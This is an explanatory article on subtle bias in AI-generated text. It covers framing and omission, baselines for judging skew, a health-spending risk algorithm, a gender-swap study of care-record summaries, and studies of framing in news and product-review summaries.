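# Subtle bias in AI-generated information: skewed framing, selective representation and the problem of "neutral" data

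## What subtle bias is, and why data are not neutral by default

Subtle bias in AI-generated information is a systematic skew in selection, emphasis, wording or depiction, and it can be present even when every statement in the output is accurate. A study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) describes in *Framing*, shows how accurate wording can sway people. Subjects were told that a disease was expected to kill 600 people, and they chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected toll. When the first programme was described with the words "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it. When the same outcome was described as "400 people will die", 22 percent did.

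Chatbots run on large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Every summary, draft or answer from such a model includes some facts, leaves out others, and presents the included facts in a particular order and tone. One model may serve millions of people, so a slant too slight to notice in a single answer can recur in the answers they all receive.

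### Framing, error and prejudice

Entman calls the difference between the two announcements framing. A writer frames a subject by selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This favours one definition of the problem, one account of its causes, one moral verdict or one remedy. A writer can make a fact more salient by putting it first, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol.

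Omissions matter just as much. Entman's example is American news coverage before the 1991 war with Iraq. Reporters covered a real dispute among political leaders over whether to fight at once or to try sanctions first and probably fight later. Hardly anyone in power argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so reporters following the ordinary rules of objective journalism did not treat that option as news, and a reader could follow the whole debate without considering it. Entman also doubts that scattering a few opposing facts through a story corrects a one-sided frame. To do that, a journalist has to make a rival interpretation as easy to notice as the dominant one.

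He also cautions that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on the reader, because salience depends on what the reader already believes. Someone with strong views on civil liberties might reject compulsory AIDS testing even if a pollster presents it purely as a matter of public health. This caution applies to most research on AI. A study that counts words in a model's output can establish a skew, but showing that the skew changes minds requires a study with readers.

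Fact-checking does not catch subtle bias because it tests claims one at a time. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, examines "informational bias", the slanted selection of true facts. Detecting it requires comparing the facts in a text with others that could have been included, and automated detectors struggle to do this. In the error analysis of *MABPD* (2026), a bias detector in which several language-model agents debate a text, omission was the most common failure, at 46 percent, followed by slanted choice of sources at 32 percent. The false alarms came mostly from neutral reports on partisan events and from disaster or crime stories full of emotive words. Looking for loaded words can therefore miss biased texts and flag neutral ones.

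Subtle bias does not require open prejudice either. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping as language that treats the members of a group as alike, sets them apart from others, and makes some trait a mark of really belonging. By this definition, even praise can stereotype, as in the paper's example of the "model minority". The paper defines erasure as language that flattens real differences between groups, or presents a set of groups as simpler than it is. Erasure often consists of a lack of representation, so a filter has no offensive word to detect.

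### Harm in depiction and harm in distribution

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) says allocative harm arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system depicts some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. One system can cause both, and *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) gives the example of language software with skewed associations between gender and occupation, which can keep women invisible among leaders and also contribute to unfair hiring.

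Allocative harm is easier to count and to argue about in court than representational harm, and researchers have tended to use it to justify work on representational harm. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 30 gave allocative harm as a motive, while only four proposed any technique for measuring or reducing it. Some papers justified work on stereotypes by how they would supposedly later affect résumé sorting, but never measured those effects. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right and to state who is harmed, how and why, because calling a behaviour "bias" is a moral judgement.

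Corvi and colleagues distinguish what a system does (it produces a stereotyping sentence) from what follows in the world (someone believes it, or feels demeaned by it). This helps to separate measurement from judgement. They hold that some harm happens at the moment of output, since each repetition of a demeaning picture helps to reinforce a social hierarchy. A sceptic can accept every count of stereotyping sentences and still ask for evidence of that reinforcement, because the counts do not measure it.

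### Skewed compared with what?

A claim that an output is skewed needs a baseline to compare it with. For a summary or an edited draft, the obvious baseline is the source text, and a researcher can list what the model dropped, softened or moved to the top. This works well unless the source is slanted, because a faithful summary will repeat the slant and the comparison won't detect it.

When there is no source text, a researcher can create a counterfactual twin of an input by changing one attribute, then run the system on both. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, describe two patient profiles that differ only in the name, one common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other among Americans of African descent. If the treatment advice is the same, the name is not the source of any bias. They warn that such tests can understate discrimination because few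 aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

Matched comparisons can also use things other than people. *Value Leakage* (2026) put nine estimation questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Claude Opus, each with a note about a bet on the answer. The question and the threshold for winning stayed fixed, and only the consequences of the bet changed. A high answer would benefit a good cause in one version and a bad cause in another. These stakes should not affect the estimate, so if it changes with them, it is skewed. A major advantage of this design is that researchers can detect the skew without knowing the right answer.

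Other studies compare a model's text with what people wrote for the same purpose. This shows whether the model departs from human practice, but that practice may itself have been unfair. Sometimes a study can check a depiction against ground truth, an independent measurement of the world such as a census or a blood test. This is the firmest baseline but also the rarest, because no such measurement exists for most questions of emphasis.

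The remaining baseline is balance, meaning equal treatment of groups or equal room for opposing sides. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a university admissions program that makes half its offers to women and half to men. They also give the standard objection that equal numbers can be the wrong target. Nobody would demand equal arrest rates for men and women for violent crime, since men commit more of it. Balance between political positions is harder still, and whether any midpoint is "neutral" is in dispute. Entman saw this difficulty in opinion polling. If three wordings of a question yield 40, 50 and 60 percent approval, people would have to agree on which wording was the most accurate, fair and complete before they could say which figure is the public's real opinion, but that is what they were arguing about.

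The same output can be biased by one of these baselines and unbiased by another. For example, a model's depiction of an occupation may match census data but fail a test of balance. So calling a model "biased" tells readers little unless the writer also states the baseline.

### Where choices enter an AI answer

Developers train chatbots on large collections of text, much of it from the web. People who publish a lot, in languages with many websites, supply more of this text than others. The developers then use programs called quality filters to remove text that isn't good enough to train on, and someone has to choose what counts as good writing.

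In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the text that passed the filters. It picks up regular associations between groups and roles along with grammar and facts. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), skewed representations in this text can lead a model to encode assumptions about who is qualified, creditworthy or employable. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers, often with human ratings or written rules. According to the same paper, this privileges the raters' own norms of professionalism, risk and appropriate behaviour. For example, a rater who prefers a calm, hedged tone will, over thousands of ratings, teach the model to use that tone for every subject.

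Two more choices come after training. The first is the system prompt, a set of instructions that a company usually places ahead of the user's message and that the user seldom sees. *Position is Power* (2025) examines whether describing a demographic group in the system prompt has a different effect than describing it in the user's message. The second is which information to use, since many chatbots now search for documents before they answer. A search program picks a handful of pages, and the model draws on some of the facts in them. Either step can skew the answer, even if the model itself is unbiased.

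Someone who sees only the finished answer usually cannot tell which stage produced a skew. Tests on outputs give good evidence that a skew exists, but finding its source requires access to the training data or an experiment that changes one stage and holds the others constant.

Many of the tests rely on a model judge, a language model that researchers use to rate or classify other texts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a guide for such a judge. The guide describes cherry-picking, missing background, and dwelling on one side's successes or the other side's failures, and it warns against inventing biases where there are none. A model judge makes it easy to rate thousands of answers, but it was built in the same stages as the models under test and may share their blind spots. Omissions may be one, since *MABPD* had trouble with them.

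Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) defines biased systems as those that discriminate systematically and unfairly, and sorts the causes by origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes that existed before the system. Technical bias comes from technical limits. For example, an airline booking screen has room for only a few flights, so the ranking rule favours whichever airline it puts on the first page. Emergent bias appears when a system is used by people or in circumstances that its designers did not anticipate, as when a bank installs a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read. These categories also fit language models fairly well. Stereotypes in web text are a preexisting bias. A search step that gives the model only the top few pages introduces technical bias, as the booking screen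 does. Emergent bias can arise when people ask a model about an election held after its training ended.

### Data as records that people made

The historians and critics in *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* dispute the common view that data are just data. The title comes from Geoffrey Bowker, who called raw data "both an oxymoron and a bad idea". In the introduction, Gitelman and Jackson (2013) argue that collecting data already involves interpretation, because somebody has to decide what counts as an instance, which categories exist and what to write down. They compare data to photographs, which early viewers thought were made by light alone, even though a photographer had chosen where to stand and where to point the camera.

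Gitelman and Jackson argue that all data come already "cooked", and they concede that hardly anyone would deny this once it is put to them. They do not conclude that objectivity is a myth. The weakness of their point is that, if it is true of all data, it cannot be used to distinguish a good dataset from a bad one.

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine a medical researcher whose program misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. The program improves when she adds records of more women, because the original data had too few. A colleague tries the same fix on a program that rates job applicants and marks women down, but it doesn't help. His data already included plenty of women, but the program had learned to predict human ratings of "suitability", and more ratings from the same source carried the same prejudice.

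Suresh and Guttag give ImageNet as a real example of skewed sampling. Researchers long used this collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures to train image recognition programs. About 45 percent of the pictures came from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India, and a program trained on them was markedly worse at recognising a bridegroom in a photograph from India or Pakistan.

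His problem was a bad proxy. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as a credit score stands in for creditworthiness. Proxies fail when they are too crude or when they are recorded differently for different groups. If a company judges its factories by counting errors but inspects one factory far more often than the rest, that factory will appear to do the worst work, and the company may then inspect it even more often.

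Data can be fairly sampled and exactly measured and still lead to harm, because they accurately describe an unequal world. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. Their example is word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that a program learns from how the word is used in a large body of text. Embeddings learned from one decade's text reflect that decade's associations between women and nursing or men and engineering. More text from the same decade would show the same associations. People have to decide whether the system should reproduce them, because the data can't settle that question.

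### Health spending in place of medical need

The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from American health care and is now some years old. The system predicted a number and wrote no text, but the case is useful here because the researchers had access to its inputs, its outputs, the quantity it was trained to predict, and the patients' later health. People who study commercial systems almost never get all of this.

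Hospitals and insurers used the program's risk scores to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration. The program did not use race as an input. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared the scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

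To see how this affected enrolment, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

This happened because the program predicted medical spending in the coming year, on the reasonable-sounding assumption that sicker people cost more. Yet among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients. The spending data were accurate, but the program treated low spending as a sign of good health. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on the likely reasons for the lower spending, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Kusner and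 Loftus note that treatment people cannot access is, by definition, cheaper.

Whether the program looks fair depends on what its scores are compared with. As predictions of spending, they were close to fair. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the scores were badly skewed as a measure of health, because Black patients had more diagnosed conditions than white patients with the same score. Diagnoses are themselves a proxy for health, and counting them would tend to understate the gap, since patients with the least access to care have fewer chances to be diagnosed. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were less healthy at a given score.

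Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new programs on the same patients, changing only the target. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the target was total cost and 26.7 percent Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Doctors had the final say on most enrolments but corrected little of the original skew. The patients who entered the programme were 19.2 percent Black, against 18.3 percent in a simulation that drew patients at random from each band of scores.

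The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They had added no patients and still left race out of the inputs.

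Researchers have since used the case to test other methods. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of inputs, as well as target, affects which patients a program selects. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a tool for spotting a distorted target before anyone builds the full system, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three targets.

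## Care records summarised differently for women and men

The hospital program gave each patient a number, so researchers could compare patients with equal scores and see who was sicker. Social workers in England increasingly get summaries a few sentences long, which are harder to compare. An older person's care file can span decades, and few workers have time to read it all. Some people have come to avoidable harm because a worker did not know an important detail in the file. A language model can condense the notes in seconds. More than half of England's local authorities use such models to support social workers, according to *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), a statement from the London School of Economics (LSE).

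The statement announced a study by Sam Rickman, who researches care policy there. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether models summarise the same needs differently when only the person's gender changes.

### One person, two records

Rickman started with "pen portraits" of 3,046 older people who received care from one London local authority between 2010 and 2020. Social workers write these short descriptions of a person's needs during an assessment. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and removed any that would describe a different situation if the pronouns changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

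Meta's model Llama 3 then wrote a gender-swapped copy of each remaining note. For example, an 87-year-old Mrs Smith who could not move around her one-bedroom flat unaided became a Mr Smith with the same age, flat and difficulty. Rickman discarded every pair whose sentences no longer matched in number or word count. That left 617 pairs, 361 based on notes about women and 256 on notes about men. The average age was 82.5.

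Four models summarised both versions of each note. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were open models from 2024, in versions small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. Each model wrote summaries at six maximum lengths, which makes 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 matched pairs. (The LSE statement mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.)

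### Counterfactual fairness when the output is text

This is a counterfactual test, and it rests on a definition of fairness that Matt Kusner and colleagues published in 2017. A system is counterfactually fair to a person if it would produce the same output in a world where that person's gender, race or other protected attribute were different and their circumstances were otherwise identical. In symbols:

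$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid A = a, X = x) \quad \text{for all } y \text{ and } a'$$

*A* is the protected attribute, *a* is its actual value and *a′* is any other value. *X* is everything else known about the person, and *Ŷ* is the system's output. The arrow means "set to". For a woman, the left side is the probability of some output *y* as she is, and the right side is the probability of that output if she had been a man. The two probabilities must be equal for every possible output.

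This is easy to check for an insurance premium but harder for a summary, because a language model generates text partly at random, so two runs on the same note will differ. If fairness required identical text, every model would fail. Rickman instead compared the tone, topics and wording of the summaries across hundreds of pairs. This test is more lenient than the formula. A model could pass on all three measures and still put a man's illness in the first sentence and a woman's in the last. Rickman acknowledges that these methods may miss such subtle framing.

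### Measuring tone

To measure tone, Rickman considered three sentiment tools, programs that score sentences as positive or negative. SiEBERT was trained on reviews and social media posts. Regard was built to detect prejudice against demographic groups. The third was based on DistilBERT, a compact language model.

Before scoring any summaries, Rickman ran the tools on the original notes, where both versions described the same needs in the same words. SiEBERT and Regard showed no significant difference between the versions. The DistilBERT tool scored the male versions lower by about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to an appendix in Rickman's working paper of the same title (2025). The gap was tiny but far too consistent to be chance, so Rickman discarded the tool, which could have made an even-handed model's summaries appear biased. The same check would be worth running on any model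 judge before trusting its ratings.

The two remaining tools, SiEBERT and Regard, are not very reassuring either. Their scores barely correlated (0.09), and as summaries got longer, Regard's scores became more positive and SiEBERT's more negative. Neither tool had been trained on care records. But both rated Gemma's summaries as more positive for women, by 0.042 on SiEBERT and 0.007 on Regard. Rickman then redrew the sample of notes 1,000 times to see how stable this was. The SiEBERT gap was significant every time and the Regard gap 962 times. For Llama 3, the tools found a significant gap in only 40 and 32 of the 1,000 samples, about what chance would produce. T5's summaries were slightly more positive for men, and the two tools gave contradictory results for BART.

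A more positive tone in care summaries can disadvantage women, because it may simply mean that the summaries mention fewer of their problems. Descriptions of what someone cannot do sound negative, but they also help that person get support.

### Topics and words

Rickman next listed terms for four themes and counted them in the summaries. The two versions of each note contained these terms equally often, so any difference between the summaries must have come from the summarising.

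| Terms counted | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5 percent more physical health terms and 8 percent more mental health terms for men than for women. Rickman calls this inclusion bias, where summaries cover different topics for women and men. The differences are modest, and the test probably overstates how certain they are because it treats each word as a separate observation, even though the same model summarised every note six times.

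The stronger evidence is for what Rickman calls linguistic bias, where summaries describe the same matter in different language. A word counted as skewed only if its use differed by gender both in the overall totals and in a regression comparing the two versions of each note, with a correction for the number of words tested. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men, though these could come from just a few notes. It used "despite" more for women, 753 times compared with 478 for men, often to describe how well a woman managed despite her impairments. No word met the test for skew in Llama 3's summaries.

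The word "text" had one of the largest gaps, appearing 5,042 times in summaries for women and 2,726 times in summaries for men. Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. Under a length limit, words about the document may leave less room for information about the person.

One pair of summaries in the study describes an 84-year-old who lives alone. In the man's summary, he has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman's reads, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had a fall and "subsequent health complications".

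The older models tended to add or drop whole facts. BART ended one woman's summary with a sentence about her "unwise decisions" on care that the man's summary lacked. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few uses for the difference to be statistically significant. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could influence a care professional.

Llama 3's good result needs a caveat, because Llama 3 had also tidied every note and written the swapped versions. Any hidden differences it introduced when swapping would affect all the comparisons. The matching word counts and equal sentiment scores make large differences unlikely, and hidden differences would not easily explain why Gemma showed a skew on the same notes when Llama 3 did not. The bigger worry is that Llama 3 was summarising text in its own phrasing, and might do worse on notes as social workers type them.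 Rickman also cites research that found higher gender bias in Llama 3 when summarising Wikipedia content.

### How accurate summaries can be unequal

If a man's summary lists an illness that the woman's doesn't, the model may have dropped it from hers or invented it in his. Rickman searched all the notes and summaries for 54 medical terms, which gave the models about 1.6 million opportunities to invent a diagnosis. They did so 18 times, 11 of them for women. So Gemma's skew came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries.

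Two accurate summaries can still be unequal. A person's notes may record both a long list of illnesses and the ability to wash and dress without help, but a short summary only has room to stress one. If summaries stress the illnesses for men and the independence for women, a worker who checks either one against the file will find support for every statement in it. The worker never sees the summary that the same person would have received as the other gender, so the pattern only shows up when someone compares hundreds of pairs.

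This argument has a gap because Rickman's search covered diagnoses but not abilities. It would not have caught a summary that wrongly described a woman as able to manage her daily activities. Some of Gemma's more positive sentences about women may therefore be factually wrong.

### From summaries to care decisions

Councils allocate care according to need. Rickman argues that social workers who rely on summaries like Gemma's may judge a woman's needs to be smaller than those of a man with the same needs, and she may then get less care. That would be an allocative harm, but the study measured only text, and no social worker read the summaries or used them to make a decision.

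The harm would occur only if a council used a model with this skew, and LSE concedes that it is unclear which models councils use. Rickman tested a version of Gemma from 2024, and later versions may not share its skew. Real files are also much longer than 500 words, and Rickman could not test whether the skew grows or shrinks with length.

The worker would also have to trust the summary, and keep trusting it after meeting the person. Rickman expects a face-to-face assessment to correct some of the first impression, but thinks it optimistic to assume it corrects all of it. There is a little evidence on how carefully workers check AI drafts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI transcription tools in social work, many of which also write summaries. According to a passage quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, social workers take full responsibility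 for these tools but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute called current approaches to evaluating the tools "limited and light-touch". Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* adds that bias in a summary can be harder to notice than a mistake in a transcript.

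All this makes the harm plausible, but nobody has measured its size. An experiment could measure it fairly cheaply by giving social workers one of the two summaries at random and asking how many hours of care the person needs.

### Tests of newer models

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed research up to mid-2024 and found that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias reported it. They warn, however, that studies that find no bias are less likely to be published. Many of the models were already old at the time, and some of the tasks, such as writing recommendation letters, had little to do with patients.

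Later results are more mixed. The largest recent test of pain treatment, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), found no reliable bias. It gave 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, the same cases with the patient's race and sex changed. In the main study, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and any differences in rated pain were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and a smaller study of four models could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses.

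Other audits have found differences. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports sex biases that were stable within each model but varied between models. Among three Chinese models in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Qwen's answers suggested that women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews also cite their own earlier audit, in which swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9 to 43.8 percent of emergency triage decisions, depending on the model.

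Figures like these can mislead, because models also change their answers for trivial reasons. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9 percent of its answers. It changed 14.1 percent when they only paraphrased a sentence. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Their method still detected a clear gender skew when a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

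This criticism weakens Rickman's study less than it weakens studies that count changed answers. Random sensitivity to wording should shift summaries in both directions, but Gemma's differences ran consistently one way. However, Rickman did not compare the gender swap with a neutral rewording, and each swap changed titles, pronouns and nouns at once. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, separates such cues by changing the patient's gender and name together, then each on its own.

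The reassuring pain results also do little to weaken Rickman's main finding, because the models in that test had to give structured answers such as a pain rating. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out, bias can appear in a model's explanation even when its final answer stays the same. The closest recent work on summaries is *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), which examined how open models summarise people's life stories. The summaries were skewed by race and gender, for example emphasising work for Black women and leisure for white women. Larger models did not necessarily do better and sometimes seemed to do worse. None of these studies repeats Rickman's test on current models, so whether current models still play down women's needs in care summaries is unknown.

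### AI tools that write clinical notes

Doctors and nurses increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent of the notes. Some notes of telephone calls recorded a physical examination, which could not have taken place. The study did not compare women with men.

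There is some direct evidence of a gender skew in experimental note-writing models. *Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* trained several small models to turn short conversations into notes. When a conversation did not make the patient's gender clear, all of them mostly defaulted to male.

*Beyond Time Saved*, a proposed framework for evaluating commercial scribes, leaves open whether they amplify or reduce the inequalities already in notes written by people. Most published evaluations have involved English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations. An article on nursing scribes, also titled *Beyond Time Saved*, describes a test of four speech recognition systems on recordings of home health care visits in the United States. All four made significantly more errors for Black patients than for white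 patients. A test like Rickman's would miss these errors because it changes the written record, and they occur before that record exists.

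## Summaries of news, product reviews and history that change what readers conclude

Rickman's study of care records compared texts without having social workers read them. In research on summaries of news, product reviews and history, some researchers count how often a model's summary changes the slant of its source. Others show summaries to readers and record what they would buy or what they believe afterwards.

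### Framing in news summaries

A one-sentence news summary leaves out nearly everything in the article, so what it keeps matters a lot. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares two summaries of the same BBC article. The human summary reports that a study found people in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both could be accurate, but "scandal" adds a judgement.

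The benchmark contains 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, each written by one of 27 AI systems. A summary counts as framed if it presents the article from an identifiable perspective, for example by assigning blame, using loaded words or leaving out facts that would support another reading.

Labelling so many summaries by hand would have taken too long, so three OpenAI models labelled each one, and the majority label counted. To check these labels, an expert in linguistics and framing analysis labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert on doubtful cases. The majority labels matched the expert's fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

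When the jury flagged a summary as framed, the expert agreed 77.8 percent of the time. When the jury did not flag a summary, the expert still found a frame in 16.3 percent of cases. Pastorino and Moosavi use these two shares to correct the jury's counts. For a set *S* of summaries, the calibrated framing rate is the average of the weights *w*:

$$FR(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_s \qquad w_s = \begin{cases} 0.778 & \text{if the jury flagged } s \\ 0.163 & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

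Suppose the jury flags 600 of a system's 1,000 summaries. The flagged summaries add 600 × 0.778 = 466.8 to the calibrated count, and the other 400 add 400 × 0.163 = 65.2. The total is 532, so the calibrated rate is 53.2 percent instead of 60 percent.

This correction limits every system's score to between 16.3 and 77.8 percent, so a gap of 10 points in the jury's counts shrinks to about 6. The weights also assume that the jury makes the same errors on every system and every topic. The 320 expert labels cover 27 systems, or about 12 per system, which is too few to check this assumption. The expert labelled only summaries written by models, so nobody knows whether the jury is equally accurate on summaries written by people.

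### Comparison with human summaries

People also frame the news when they summarize it. Across six topics, the calibrated framing rate of human summaries ranged from 31 percent for health and science to about 53 percent for political news. Nearly all the more capable models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, exceeded the human rate for political news, and many also exceeded the human rate for health and science.

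Smaller models such as BART often scored below the human rate, but Pastorino and Moosavi do not take this as a sign of fairness. These models often wrote poor summaries, and a garbled sentence may lack the structure to express a frame.

The results on model size seem to conflict. Overall, large models framed significantly more than small ones, but within a single family, such as T5, larger versions tended to frame slightly less (a correlation of −0.44). Developers train different families differently, so the overall gap may have little to do with size. Training does seem to matter, since models with extra training on this collection of BBC summaries had framing rates roughly 8 to 19 points lower than the same models without it. But the BBC summaries are also the human baseline, so this drop may show only that models can learn to imitate the BBC's style.

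Length may explain part of the gap between models and people, since a longer text has more room for a frame. Framed summaries averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, while the human summaries in this collection are single sentences. But Pastorino and Moosavi found only a weak correlation between length and framing (0.19), and think that length alone cannot account for it.

A yes-or-no label also gives one loaded word the same score as a thoroughly one-sided account. It does not record which way a summary leans, so two systems with equal rates could slant the news in opposite directions. The label does not show whether a model added the frame or took it from the article. The summaries are all in English and come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current chatbots.

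### Changed sentiment in reviews and interviews

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego had models summarise 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews from CNN and NPR. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. A summary counted as having changed the framing if its label differed from its source's. This happened in 26.42 percent of cases, averaged across all the models.

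They also tested whether summaries favour the start of a text, which could skew the summary of a review that opens with praise and ends with complaints. They split each source into three equal parts and used a program to score how similar the summary was to each. In 10.12 percent of cases, the summary was clearly more similar to the beginning than to the middle.

The first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reported lower figures for both, at 21.86 and 5.94 percent. It covered GPT-3.5, two Llama models and Microsoft's small Phi-3. During peer review, Alessa and colleagues added newer Qwen and Gemma models, which changed the sentiment of 45.9 and 41.9 percent of the interviews, compared with 22 to 26 percent for the original four. These two additions account for the whole increase, so the headline average depends heavily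 on which models the researchers included.

Some of the changes may also be errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini. In a check on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it mislabelled 8 percent of the sources and, independently, 8 percent of the summaries, those errors alone would produce apparent changes in about 15 percent of pairs. In the first version, GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models changed the framing of 14.5 to 16 percent of reviews, which is about the same rate. The judge's errors probably explain less than this, because a review that is hard to label is likely to stay hard to label after summarising, and the two mistakes would then often cancel out. Even so, a rate of 15 percent is not much evidence of bias by itself.

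One of the paper's examples is doubtful for a similar reason. A customer calls a Samsung tablet fun and useful and praises its apps, then complains about the storage, speakers and battery and decides to return it. GPT-3.5's summary briefly mentions the good points, lists several faults and says the customer is returning the tablet. The judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so this counted as a change of framing. But the review was arguably negative too, since the customer wrote "I am disappointed" and decided to return the tablet.

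A peer reviewer objected that summarising always involves choosing what to emphasise, and that without human-written summaries for comparison, the study could not show whether models did worse than people. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the customer's opinion, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The senior reviewer accepted this argument for reviews but not for interviews, writing that if every part were equally valid, "there would be no point in summarization." Alessa and colleagues conceded that their study could not show whether models did worse than people. They argued that companies use models at a scale no human summarisers could match, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable.

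### What shoppers said they would buy

The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had tested whether the changes affected anyone's decisions. Alessa and colleagues then tested this with neutral or negative product reviews that a model had wrongly summarised as positive. The products included headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants read either the original reviews or the summaries, and said whether they would buy each product.

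People who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for people who read the original reviews. The published abstract and UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, both report this as "32 percent more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points. The unrounded figures in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* are 83.7 and 52.3 percent, a gap of 31.4 points, which means that summary readers were 60 percent more likely to buy. They were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more.

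The gap is large, but the experiment had only 70 participants. The statistical test must have counted each purchase decision separately, because its result (a chi-squared of 78) is higher than 70 people could produce with one decision each. Counting this way probably overstates how certain the result is, as with Rickman's counts of health terms. The texts also differed in length, not only in sentiment.

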